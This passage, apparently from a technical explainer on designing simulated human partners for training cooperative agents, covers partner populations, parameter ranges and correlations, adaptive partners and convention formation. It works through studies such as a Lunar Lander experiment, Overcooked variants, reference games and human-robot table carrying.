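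| Parameter value | Error in predicting actions (cross-entropy) | House complete after 3 minutes | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 39% | 60% | 82% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 26% | 44% | 75% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 21% | 36% | 65% |
| People | – | 25% | 42% | 80% |

With a value of 50, the builder predicted single actions best but built too slowly. The researchers chose 30, which closely matched people's pace for the first five minutes. With a value of 10, the result after ten minutes was closer to people's, but the builder worked much too fast at the start.

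Step 6 can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in average scores. Suppose people and simulated partners both make a certain mistake 20% of the time. If the partners' mistakes are independent, a partner that has just made the mistake has a 20% chance of making it again. But if one person in five always makes it and the others never do, a person who has just made it will always make it again. When people repeat a mistake and the simulator doesn't, the limit is wrong or the simulator lacks a habit, and more noise won't fix either problem.

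When few situations recur exactly, a neural network can help find the mistakes that many people share. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained networks on moves from nearly 11 million games of four-in-a-row and compared the best one with a planning model. If only the planning model predicts a move badly, it is missing a pattern, but if both do, people may simply be unpredictable. After examining these cases, the researchers added a bias in opening moves, a way for players to overlook certain moves, and changes to planning near the end of a game. The improvement was modest. The planning model's average error had been 0.30 higher than the network's on a logarithmic scale, and a version that weighted defence differently reduced the planning model's error by 0.03.

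This comparison can miss personal habits, because the network's only input was the current board. A network that also receives a person's earlier actions can detect some of these habits. In *AssistanceZero*, removing the memory from the cloned builder raised its error in predicting people's actions from 1.89 to 2.13.

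## Varying the partner to cover differences among people

A simulated partner can match the average person exactly and still be a poor training partner, because an agent works with individuals. In the rely-or-hedge game, relying earns 10 points if the partner responds correctly and 0 otherwise, while hedging always earns 6. Suppose half of all people respond correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. An agent trained with a partner who is correct 60% of the time has no reason to prefer either option, and it averages 6 points with people whichever one it learns to choose.

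An agent that knew which group each person belonged to would rely on people in the first group, earning 9 points, and hedge with people in the second, earning 6, for an average of 7.5.

The agent can get part of this gain by relying on a new person once and watching how they respond. It earns 6 points on average in that round, the same as hedging, and the person's response then changes what it should do next.

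| First response | How often | Chance that the person is in the reliable half | Chance of a correct response next time | Better choice | Average points next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 75% | 75% | Rely | 7.5 |
| Wrong | 40% | 12.5% | 37.5% | Hedge | 6 |

The average for the next round is 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.9 points, so one observation recovers 0.9 of the missing 1.5 points. A second observation raises the average only to 7.08. The agent also makes lasting mistakes, because one reliable person in ten gets the first response wrong, and the agent then hedges and learns nothing more about them.

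An agent can learn this strategy only from partners that differ from one another. If every training partner is correct 60% of the time, whether one response is correct gives no information about the next. But some differences don't change the agent's best choice. If half of people were correct 90% of the time and half 70%, the agent would do better to rely on all of them, so it would gain nothing by telling them apart.

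### Drawing a population of partners

A designer can build a varied population as follows.

1. Choose the parameters that change the agent's best response, such as reaction time in a fast game or depth of reasoning in a reference game.
2. Take the range of each parameter from studies of people, along with any evidence about which parameters go together.
3. Draw a partner at the start of each episode and keep its parameters fixed until the end.
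4. Give the agent a memory of the episode so far.
5. Hold out some partners for testing, including some from outside the training range.
6. Compare the spread of the partners' behaviour with the spread among people.

Robotics engineers use a similar method, domain randomization, which varies physical conditions such as friction and mass during training. According to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), it tends to produce overly conservative policies when conditions vary widely, and a common remedy is to let the robot estimate the hidden conditions from its recent experience. Some evidence suggests that estimating hidden differences also helps with human partners. In the 119-person study in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, the adaptive agent scored higher than other agents, including a plain best response to a population of partners.

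*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) tested a robot with memory on partners outside the training range. In the main task, a simulated robot arm scratched an itch for a person with limited movement. The simulated people differed in where the itch was and, in one population, in how much effort they put into moving. The robot had to infer these differences from how the person moved. A neural network condensed the last four time steps into four numbers, and the researchers trained it to predict the person's next movement and to choose the robot's action.

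In training, the itches were in three of four areas of the arm, and the held-out people had itches in the fourth. The table gives the reward relative to an ideal agent's. The last column is for an ordinary network with memory that did not learn to predict movements.

| Task and population | People within the training range | People outside it | People outside it, ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
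| Moving someone to a hidden target | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, three levels of effort | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Learning to predict the partner helped with unfamiliar people in all four cases, but the reward still dropped when people were outside the training range. A test that held out partners at random would not have shown this drop, because every held-out partner would have resembled some training partner. The most varied population was also the hardest to learn from, even within its range. All the people were simulated, and He and colleagues consider the lack of realistic populations the method's main limitation.

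For step 6, a designer can compare differences between groups as well as averages. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compares its simulated novices and experts with the first and last games that real participants played without help. If people change with practice much less than the simulated novices and experts differ, the simulated range is too wide for those users. The study also found that its simulated users spoke far more often than people, who mostly worked in silence, so a varied population can still share a habit that people lack.

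### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

If an agent trains only with simulated partners who are correct 65% to 75% of the time, it learns to rely on its partner whatever happens. Relying is the better choice with all of them. With a person who is correct 30% of the time, the agent then earns 3 points a round when it could earn 6 by hedging. Remembering past rounds doesn't help, because hedging after a partner's failure was never the better choice in training.

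Ranges from published studies can be too narrow if the participants were similar. In *Quantitative evaluation of age-related decline in control of preprogramed movement*, for example, the mean reaction time was 0.23 seconds for people aged 20 to 30 and 0.31 seconds for people aged 60 to 70. A designer who took the range from the younger group would leave out most of the older group.

Drawing simulated partners from too wide a range makes the agent overcautious. Suppose real people are all correct about 80% of the time, but the designer, to be safe, draws partners anywhere between 0% and 100%. The average partner is correct half the time, so relying on a new one earns 5 points on average and hedging earns 6. Testing a new partner by relying on them therefore loses an average of one point in the first round. A game of up to three rounds is too short to recover that point, so the agent's best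 response is to hedge throughout. It then earns 6 points a round with real people, when relying on them would earn an average of 8. In longer games, testing the partner increases the agent's expected total, but the agent still hedges if the first test fails, which happens with one person in five.

Experiments with robots show both effects. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The robot's error in keeping to a set forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.265 with wide ones and 0.201 with ranges in between. The choice of ranges made little difference to the errors in sideways speed and turning.

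Training on a range that covers the test conditions doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), agents trained on broad ranges that overlapped with the test conditions did not consistently beat agents trained on narrower ones. On one task, turning an object with a simulated finger, narrow ranges worked well even though the test conditions lay outside them.

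*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important quantities as accurately as practical and then varying only what remains uncertain. People, unlike friction, differ from one another and respond to what the robot does, so these results are only a guide for simulating them. Some of the variation in a simulated partner reflects uncertainty that more measurement would remove, but the rest reflects real differences between people, which the designer has to keep.

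### Parameters that go together

Drawing each parameter separately can produce partners unlike any real person, even if every range is right. Suppose half of people react slowly but plan ahead, the other half react quickly and don't plan, and everyone responds correctly 80% of the time. If the designer draws speed and planning independently, a quarter of the partners will be slow and not plan, and another quarter will be fast and plan. The first group might respond correctly 10% of the time and the second 90%.

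After one wrong response from a partner in such a population, the chance that the partner gets the next one right is only 36%, so the agent hedges unless many rounds remain. Real people are all correct 80% of the time, so a wrong response is just a slip and the agent should keep relying on them. Instead, it gives up on one person in five after the first round and loses 2 points in every later round with that person.

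Traffic simulations have this problem too. For example, drivers' reaction times are related to how hard they brake. Drawing such values separately can make the gaps between cars more variable than giving each simulated driver all the values of one real driver. The simplest remedy for simulated partners is also to copy full sets of values from real individuals, but this requires measuring every parameter in the same people.

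Without such measurements, a designer has to guess, and assuming too strong a link is also a mistake. Simmons and colleagues use a single number to set how well a partner notices changes in speed and in tilt, assuming that people who are good at noticing one are good at noticing the other. *Examining the relationship between ssVEP and psychophysical measures of contrast sensitivity* describes studies that found only weak correlations between basic visual tasks, including one that gave 40 people six tests. If the same is true of speed and tilt, each simulated partner's two abilities match more closely than they do in real people.

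Traits measured in one task may not carry over to another. *Stable individual differences in strategies within, but not between, visual search tasks* found that people searched consistently when they repeated a task, but their strategy in one task explained only about 4% of the variation in strategy in another. The best evidence about which parameters vary together across people therefore comes from people doing the same task as the agent.

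A designer can also check these links after building the partners. *COGENT* (2026), which simulates computer users, compared the relationships among the simulated users' internal states with those that people reported. The order from weakest to strongest was similar (a rank correlation of 0.86), but the sizes of the relationships and their links to behaviour were less accurate.

### Partners with sampled delays in a landing game

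In a paper published in October 2026, Simmons and colleagues tested this approach in a version of Lunar Lander, a standard reinforcement learning task. The 45 training partners control the side thrusters, and each has its own limits, drawn from these ranges.

| Limit | Range across partners |
|---|---|
| Delay in processing what it sees | 80–110 ms |
| Delay in carrying out an action | 60–80 ms |
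| Pause before it can act again | 120–150 ms |
| Smallest change in speed it notices | 7–11% of the last speed it noticed, with a fixed minimum |
| Smallest change in tilt it notices | About 2.6–4.6°, and less when nearly upright |

The researchers drew the three delays independently. Each delay also varied from moment to moment, with occasional longer lapses. The partner kept acting on an old value until the change was large enough to notice. Every partner first learned to fly the whole craft alone under its own limits. The researchers then froze the partner and used only its control of the side thrusters.

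All the partners pursue the same reward, so they differ only in their limits and how they learned to cope with them. Simmons and colleagues chose not to give partners different goals because the designer would have to invent the goals, whereas reaction times can be measured.

The delays may still be too short. The first two total 140 to 190 milliseconds, excluding lapses. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports a mean reaction time of 238 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 28, when people press a button as soon as they see a signal. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a player who watches a craft begin to tilt has more warning. But the novices in the study also took about twice as long as the partners to correct a tilt.

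**Comparison with people.** In a pilot, 20 people who were new to the game each flew ten landings alone. The researchers had the 45 partners and 45 agents without any limits fly the same landings, then compared the groups on 22 measures, such as how long each press lasted. They combined the measures into an energy distance,

E(X, Y) = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are two players drawn at random from one group, Y and Y′ are two from the other, and E|X − Y| is the average difference between X and Y. The distance is 0 only if the two groups have the same distribution, so it also detects differences in spread. For example, if half of people score 0 and half score 10, while every simulated partner scores 5, the averages are equal but the energy distance is 2 × 5 − 5 − 0 = 5.

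The distance from people was 4.12 for the constrained partners and 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. For comparison, the researchers split the 20 people into random halves 2,000 times. The distance between the halves averaged 1.19 and lay between 0.57 and 3.03 in 95% of the splits. The constrained partners are therefore more like people than the unconstrained agents are, but still clearly different from people. With so few people, Simmons and colleagues are more confident about which group is closer to people than about the exact distances.

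| Measure | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time with side thrusters idle | 70% | 57% | 71% |
| Time with all engines idle | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Bias towards one side (0 = none) | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Average score | 77 | 109 | 286 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 211 | 50 | 8 |

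The constrained partners were closer to people than the unconstrained agents were on 15 of the 22 measures, and the closest match was the length of their side-thruster presses. They were further from people in how much time they spent idle, how evenly they used the two sides and how slowly they corrected a tilt. These differences matter for training because the partner's job is to run the side thrusters. A partner that is busier than people gives the agent more help than people will. People also tend to favour one side, and an agent can't practise compensating for this with partners that barely do.

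The constrained partners' scores vary much too little. They cluster in the middle, whereas the people in the pilot tended either to land consistently or to succeed rarely, like the two halves of the population in the rely-or-hedge game.

**Results with other programs.** Simmons and colleagues compared their method with three others. In fictitious co-play, the partners are copies of agents saved at several stages of training. In their version of population-based training, each agent practises with 45 others from one population. In joint training, an agent and its partner learn together. The researchers trained ten agents with each method and tested them with 15 new partners from each of the four sources. The table gives the average return (the total reward in a game).

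| Agent's training | New partners from the same source | Partners from the other three sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

Only the agents trained with constrained partners did better with partners from other sources, by 63 points. Simmons and colleagues point out that constrained partners are the hardest for every agent to work with, so these agents started from the lowest score and had the most room to improve. Judging from their other figures, agents from population-based training averaged about 193 with constrained partners and 271 with the rest, an even larger difference. The 63-point rise therefore mostly reflects how difficult constrained partners are.

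A fairer comparison uses only partners unfamiliar to both kinds of agent. In that comparison, the agents trained with constrained partners scored 4.5 points less than those from population-based training and 4.0 points more than those from fictitious co-play, but neither difference was statistically significant. They scored 27.5 points more than the jointly trained agents. When paired with constrained partners, they scored 20.8 points more than the agents from fictitious co-play, but only they had trained with partners of that kind.

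So far, sampling human limits has made the partners resemble people more closely but has not raised the agents' scores. The planned study will test whether the agents do better with people, and whether people and programs rank the agents in the same order. In it, 100 people will play 20 games with each kind of agent and 40 games alone. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

### Variety from training checkpoints

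Fictitious co-play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, needs no measurements of people. It trains 32 partners by self-play in separate runs and keeps three copies of each, one from before training, one from when the partner earned half its final reward, and one from the end. The separate runs produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier copies add less skilled partners without extra training. The final agent, which has a memory, trains with all 96 frozen copies.

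Training with the earlier copies as well as the finished ones raised the team's score from 4.7 to 10.6 soups per game with a cloned human proxy, and from 1.0 to 8.6 with an untrained partner. Also varying the design of the partners' neural networks brought no further gain. Removing the earlier copies significantly lowered scores with people too, possibly because people often stood still, which partners in self-play rarely do.

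An untrained network behaves differently from a human beginner. A beginner in a kitchen game knows what a pot is for but may be slow to find the right key, while an untrained network presses keys more or less at random. In the landing game, an untrained partner crashed the craft so often that the agent had nothing to learn from, so Simmons and colleagues had to save their copies at one third, two thirds and all of peak performance.

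### Variety from hidden preferences

All the partners in fictitious co-play learn to maximize the game's score, so the pool described earlier contained no partner that cooked tomato soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* addresses this with hidden-utility self-play, which gives partners goals of their own.

1. List events in the game, such as picking up an onion or putting a dish on a counter, and draw a random weight for each.
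2. Train two agents together. One maximizes the weighted sum of the events, and the other maximizes the game's score.
3. Repeat with new weights, and keep the partners whose event counts differ most from each other.
4. Add partners that pursue the game's score, and train the final agent with the whole pool.

The paper proves that every fixed way of playing is the best policy for some hidden reward. The proof allows any reward, but the method uses only weighted sums of the listed events, so a designer who leaves out an event also leaves out people who care about it. The weights are also random rather than based on measurements of what people like.

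Without step 3, the pool grew from 36 partners to 54 and the agent scored lower in two of three kitchens, because near-duplicates take up training time without adding variety.

The researchers tested the agents with ten scripted partners that differed from every partner in the pool. The gap was by far the largest with a script that only put tomatoes in the pot, where the hidden-utility agent scored 277.9 and an agent trained by fictitious co-play scored 15.6. With three of the other scripts, the hidden-utility agent did no better, or only marginally better, than the best alternative.

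The researchers then divided 60 people among five kitchens. In the three kitchens with only onions, the hidden-utility agent scored clearly higher in one and about the same in the other two. In a kitchen with several kinds of soup, it scored 382.5, compared with 323.5 for the best alternative, mainly because it used a pot that the others neglected. In the kitchen where tomatoes were far away, it put the wrong ingredient in a pot of tomatoes 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 for fictitious co-play. When people there chose onions, it scored 340.3 and fictitious co-play scored 343.7, so preparing for unusual preferences barely lowered its score with people who had none.

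An agent can't learn a behavior from its training partners if none of them show it. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) used a learned model to generate new partners from existing ones. When no partner in the original pool cooked with tomatoes, the resulting agent didn't learn to either. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that adding more varied partners often isn't enough for reliable coordination with new ones. They create variety by blocking off some of the game's situations during training, which exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners.

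The constrained partners in the landing game differ in their limits but all have the same preferences, while the biased cooks in the kitchen differ in their preferences but all react instantly. A designer could sample both limits and preferences for each partner, but would then need to know how the two are correlated in people, for example whether slow players also prefer safer plans.

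## Building partners that learn conventions during play

People change how they play as they get used to a partner, but most of the simulated partners described so far don't. An agent trained with a simulated cook that always goes round the kitchen clockwise can learn to do the same, but it can't learn that a real cook might change direction after two collisions, because nothing it does in training changes the simulated cook's habits. Training with partners whose stable traits differ teaches the agent to recognise which kind of partner it has, but not that its behaviour could change that partner.

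*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) divides the human models used in robot training into open-loop models, which act independently of the robot, and interactive models, which adapt to what it does. Many simulated partners fall in between because they react to the agent, for example by stepping aside, but don't change how they react from one game to the next.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) compared training with fixed partners to training with partners that adapt to the agent, using a version of Overcooked where two cooks have to settle on one of three salads without talking. Agents trained with fixed partners succeeded in about 95% of episodes with that kind of partner, but in 35% to 63% of episodes with adaptive partners, depending on the agent's design. Training the same designs with adaptive partners raised success with new adaptive partners to between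 68% and 92%.

### Why the speed of learning matters

Suppose an agent and a simulated partner choose between conventions A and B for ten rounds. Matching on A earns 5 points, matching on B earns 10, and a mismatch earns nothing. The partner keeps a count for each convention. In each round, it chooses a convention with probability proportional to that convention's count, then adds one to the count for the convention the agent chose.

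With starting counts of 3 for A and 1 for B, the partner plays A 75% of the time in the first round. If the agent always plays B, the partner's chance of playing B rises from 1/4 to 2/5, then to 3/6, and reaches 10/13, or 77%, in the tenth round. With starting counts of 30 and 10, the partner also begins by playing A 75% of the time, but it changes more slowly, and its chance of playing B in the tenth round is only 19/49, or 39%.

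| Partner | Starting counts (A, B) | Agent always plays A | Agent always plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns | – | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| Learns slowly | 30, 10 | 38.7 | 32.3 |
| Learns fast | 3, 1 | 43.3 | 59.6 |

Of these two policies, the agent should choose B with the fast learner and A with the other two partners. The policies earn about the same when the starting counts are 12 and 4. With the slow learner, always playing B becomes the better policy if the game lasts 23 rounds or more.

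All three partners behave identically in the first round, so a designer can't use recordings of people who play only once to decide which partner to build. Even long recordings may not help much if the other player never challenges the person's habit. After nine rounds in which the agent plays A, the fast learner plays A 92% of the time and the slow one 80%. After nine rounds of B, they play B 77% and 39% of the time, so they are much easier to tell apart.

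### A listener who learns what words mean

When two people repeatedly describe the same unfamiliar shapes to each other, their messages get shorter. Someone may start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and say just "martini" a few rounds later. An RSA listener with a fixed lexicon can't learn such a convention. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) extends RSA to people who are uncertain what words mean to their partner.

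1. Start with a belief about how speakers in general use each word.
2. When a new speaker arrives, use this as the starting belief about that speaker's lexicon.
3. After each message, choose an object by averaging over the possible lexicons, giving more weight to the likelier ones.
4. On learning which object the speaker meant, raise the probability of every lexicon that would have made the message a sensible choice.
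5. Give older rounds less weight, so that an early misunderstanding fades. With a decay of 0.8 per round, a message from five rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one.
6. Update the belief about speakers in general, and carry it over to the next speaker.

Let φ be this speaker's lexicon, Θ the pattern across all speakers, and D what has happened so far with this speaker. Steps 4 and 6 both follow from

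P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) P(φ | Θ) P(Θ).

The data are direct evidence about φ but only indirect evidence about Θ, so the listener learns about one speaker faster than about speakers in general. Suppose each speaker uses a certain word for either the circle or the square, and the listener at first considers every split of the population between the two meanings equally likely. After many rounds with one speaker who uses the word for the circle, the listener is almost certain what that speaker means by it, but gives only a 2/3 chance that the next speaker will use it the same way. After three speakers who all use the word for the circle, the chance is 4/5.

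The same model can also simulate the speaker, and this explains why messages start long. Suppose the speaker thinks that each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener. Sending one word would mislead the listener 45% of the time, but sending both would mislead the listener only if both were wrong, or 20% of the time. In about half of cases the two words would conflict, and the listener would have to guess.

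The speaker scores a message by 0.76 times the average log-probability that the listener gives the target, minus 0.24 for each word. If a misled listener still gives the target a 1% chance, two words initially score −1.45 and one word scores −1.81, so the speaker uses two. Once the speaker is 90% sure of each word's meaning, two words score −0.61 and one word scores −0.59, so the speaker uses one. In 1,000 simulated pairs, the average message fell from about 1.5 words to about 1.

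Hawkins and colleagues tested the model's predictions with 92 people in groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, describing four tangrams, which are abstract shapes made of puzzle pieces. Every shape came up four times with each partner. Messages became about 17% shorter with each repetition and longer again when the partner changed. However, the first messages to each new partner were about 18% shorter than the first messages to the previous one.

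A model that treats all partners as one person predicts no lengthening when the partner changes. A model that learns about each partner separately predicts that people will start from the same length with each new partner. Only the model with both levels predicts all three patterns.

The experiment supports this pattern of learning, but it doesn't establish how fast a simulated listener should learn, because the researchers chose the parameter values and checked that the patterns held over a range of them. Designers can use human learning curves to narrow the choice of values. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 163 pairs of people described ten tangrams repeatedly, and their messages shortened fastest in the early rounds.

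A learning rate from one task may not suit another. When the speaker chose true words at random, Naszádi and colleagues' listeners mostly kept choosing the same kind of object through 24 ambiguous messages, even though they found out the right answer each time. A simulated listener that changed its choices after a few of those messages would learn faster than people did.

### A person who may give way

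A second design doesn't use language and models how people respond when a partner wants to do a task differently. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) used the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, which lets its sensors detect the exit, or turn it the other way. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move. The simulated person has an adaptability α between 0 and 1 and acts as follows.

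1. Start with a preferred way of turning the table.
2. Look back over the last k steps and identify the direction that the robot chose most often, and the direction that the person chose most often.
3. If they differ, switch to the robot's direction with probability α, and otherwise keep to the person's own.
4. Occasionally do something else, to allow for unexpected behaviour.

The robot doesn't know α, the chance that the person gives way, so it estimates it from the person's responses. Suppose it starts by treating values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. After each refusal, it multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results to sum to 1. The estimated chance that the person gives way next time falls to 25% after one refusal, 17% after two and 11% after three.

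Suppose the better direction is worth 20 points and the other 15, and each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth. If the robot yields, the team gets 15. Insisting once more gets the team 20 if the person gives way, and 13.5 if the person refuses and the robot then yields. Insisting is worthwhile when the chance that the person gives way is above 23%, so the robot insists until the second refusal and then yields.

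The memory length, k, also matters. In a pilot with 30 people, the researchers set k to 1, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept switching directions at the same time, like two pedestrians in a corridor. When people went back to their original direction, the robot had just been using that direction, so it treated the switch as adaptation to its own choice. With k = 3, it treated the same behaviour as a refusal to adapt.

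In the main experiment, 69 people played an online version in which the starting position encouraged them to choose the worse direction. Of those who worked with the robot that estimated α, 57% changed to the better direction, compared with 26% of those who worked with a robot that learned their preference by switching roles with them.

Later experiments in the same paper suggest that α isn't a stable trait. When 43 people repeated the table task, only 13% of those who had insisted on their own way the first time changed in the second part. When another 58 people did the table task and then passed the robot in a hallway, 79% of those who had insisted with the table insisted again. Several said they expected the robot to give in because it had done so before. A simulated person with a constant α doesn't learn to expect this, so an agent that trains with one can't learn that yielding makes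 people more stubborn later.

People's willingness to adapt also depends on what the robot says. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) gave the simulated person a separate probability of following a spoken request. They estimated each person's adaptability as the fraction of disagreements in which the person switched, and estimated the probability of following spoken requests in the same way. In an experiment with 151 people, 60% adapted to a robot that only pushed the table, while everyone adapted to one that could also say which way to turn it. When the robot instead said that it thought it knew the best way, 79% adapted, and some people didn't believe it.

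A designer could let adaptability change with the person's trust in the robot. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that updates its estimate of a person's trust and uses it to plan. The robot improved teamwork on a table-clearing task, which the researchers tested with 201 people in simulation and 20 working with a real robot. The results also suggested that maximizing trust may not improve the team's performance.

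### A language model that learns from earlier rounds

In the third design, the simulated listener is a language model that can interpret images, and its input includes all the earlier rounds of the game. It can connect "the patio" with a picture because the speaker used that phrase for the same picture before, so the designer doesn't write a learning rule. This learning lasts only until the end of the game because the model's weights stay fixed.

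In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues used such a listener to train speakers. Each simulated game had four images and 20 rounds, so every image came up five times.

1. In each round, have the speaker generate four descriptions of the target.
2. Show each one to the listener, along with the earlier rounds, and record which image it picks.
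3. Find the shortest description that led to the right image.
4. Train the speaker to prefer it to every longer description and every description that failed.
5. Pick one of the four at random to become part of the game's history, and go on to the next round.

The speaker learns to shorten its messages from one round to the next because a short description succeeds more often once the listener has seen the earlier rounds. Step 4 never rewards the shortening itself.

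The researchers then replaced the simulated listener with people. They recruited 65 people for games with photographs and 60 for games with tangrams. Each person played one game with the main speaker and one with a comparison speaker. After incomplete games were excluded, 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams remained, about half of them with the main speaker. Over the course of a game with photographs, the main speaker's messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

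Both parts of the reward were necessary. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages started much longer and grew another 7% during the game. With a speaker trained on brevity alone, a simulated listener chose almost at random in games with photographs.

The training used human language but no recordings of people developing conventions. The original model couldn't describe tangrams distinctively, so the researchers first trained its image-processing network on people's descriptions of them. They separated these descriptions from their original games, so the model never saw one person describe the same shape more and more briefly. The simulated listener for photographs also learned from human-written captions.

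This listener is weak as a cognitive model because no parameter sets how quickly it learns, and the researchers didn't match its learning to people's. It worked well enough here, perhaps because reusing words from an earlier message is safe with almost any listener who remembers that message. Language drift was also possible, but the human tests show that any drift did not prevent communication.

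### Learning from how people shorten messages

A designer can also teach a speaker to form conventions without a simulated listener. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used a program to search 2,000 television scripts for places where a character first mentioned something at length and later referred to it more briefly. They used these examples to make about 11,000 pairs that trained a language model to prefer the shorter wording for a later mention. They used another 10,000 pairs to train it to keep the longer wording for a first mention, when the listener can't yet know what the short one means. The model also learned to write a marker before each repeated mention.

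After training, two models played a word game in which the speaker describes everyday objects without naming them. Over six repetitions, one model's messages shrank by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and the other's by 14%. Accuracy rose as the messages got shorter. Without the training, both models often made their messages longer, as did two leading commercial models of the time.

Human speakers reached 17.3 characters in the same game, but the researchers excluded 35.5% of the people they recorded because those speakers kept introducing new words, probably after misreading the instructions. If some users also do this outside the laboratory, a simulated speaker based on the remaining people would be too consistent.

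The 26% and 41% reductions aren't comparable, because the games and the units of length were different and the listener in the word game was a language model. Scripts show a model how people shorten a phrase but give it no signal about whether its own listener understood. Simulated play provides that signal, but its accuracy depends on the simulated listener. Such feedback could also teach a model to return to a longer description when the listener seems confused, which Hua and colleagues leave for future work.

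### When the partner learns too fast

An agent that trains with the fast learner in the ten-round game always plays B, as if its partner will learn to follow that convention. People who learn slowly rarely do, so it earns 32.3 points with them when it could have earned 38.7. The opposite mistake loses more points in this game. An agent that trains with the slow learner always plays A, and with people who learn fast it earns 43.3 points when it could have earned 59.6.

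The agents in Biswas and colleagues' study learned to lead for a similar reason. The researchers first trained simulated partners with several fixed cooks, each of which always made the same salad. These partners learned to wait, and committed to a salad after the other cook in 85.5% of episodes. The final agent then trained with the partners that waited, so it learned to choose first.

In a study with 25 participants, teams succeeded in 79.6% of episodes with this agent and 52.0% with an agent of a different design that had trained with fixed partners. People also rated the first agent as more adaptive. But the three salads were worth the same, so nobody lost anything by following. In another version, each partner could make only some of the salads and so couldn't always follow, which gave the agent a reason to check first. It learned to pick up one ingredient and watch the partner's response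 before committing to a salad.

Several tests can reveal that a simulated partner learns too fast.

- **Compare learning curves.** Have people play with a program that departs from their usual convention, and record how soon they switch. After a single round of B, the fast learner plays B 40% of the time and the slow one 27%.
- **Freeze the partner.** Test the agent with a partner that never changes. An agent that always plays B earns 25 points, compared with 37.5 for one that always plays A, so a sharp drop shows how much it relies on the partner to adapt.
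- **Count who gives way.** If the simulated partner usually follows the agent but people seldom do, the simulated partner is too compliant.
- **Change the learning rule.** In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a robot car plans with a simple model of how drivers adapt, but its test partner follows a more complicated one. The simulated driver remembers the robot over 20 merges, becomes cautious when unsure of it, and turns aggressive when it stays predictable.

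If people's learning rates vary, the designer can draw a rate for each partner at the start of the game. With equal numbers of fast and slow learners, always playing B averages 45.9 points and always playing A averages 41.0. An agent that knew each partner's learning rate would average 49.2, so an agent benefits from learning to recognise the slow learners early.

### When the partner never tires or objects

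An agent trained with a simulated partner that never quits can't learn that pushiness may drive people away. Suppose that after each mismatch in the ten-round game, a person has a 25% chance of quitting for good. With the fast learner, always playing B then earns 31.1 points on average, while always playing A earns 35.7. Only 36% of people facing an agent that always plays B are still playing in the tenth round. An agent whose training partner can't quit would still learn to play B, because B earns 59.6 points in its simulation.

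The table-carrying experiment included a robot like this for comparison. It never yielded, so everyone who finished the task had to adopt the better direction. People rated it as less trustworthy than the robot that could yield, and 20% of them commented negatively on its behaviour. A simulation that scored only the table's final position would miss this and rank the robot best of the three. In the pilots for the later study of spoken requests, people who lost trust in a robot that didn't adapt were hesitant to work with it again, an effect that would appear only in later sessions.

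Simulating impatience helps only if the simulated users lose patience in much the same way people do. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions using simulated users that lost patience according to a simple rule. Real participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect the rule was not designed to capture. The researchers suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, but continue while something important is missing. A better simulated user would therefore base its patience on the information the assistant still lacks.

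A designer can look for hidden burdens on people by letting them leave whenever they like and recording when they do. Asking the same people back for another session shows whether they avoid the agent later. Questionnaires can detect strain that doesn't show up in scores. In the study of salad-making agents, people reported feeling less time pressure with the agent that had trained with adaptive partners. The designer can also give the simulated partner a small chance of quitting after each mismatch and retrain the agent. If the agent's policy changes, the result depends on an assumption about people's patience, which needs to be checked against human data.

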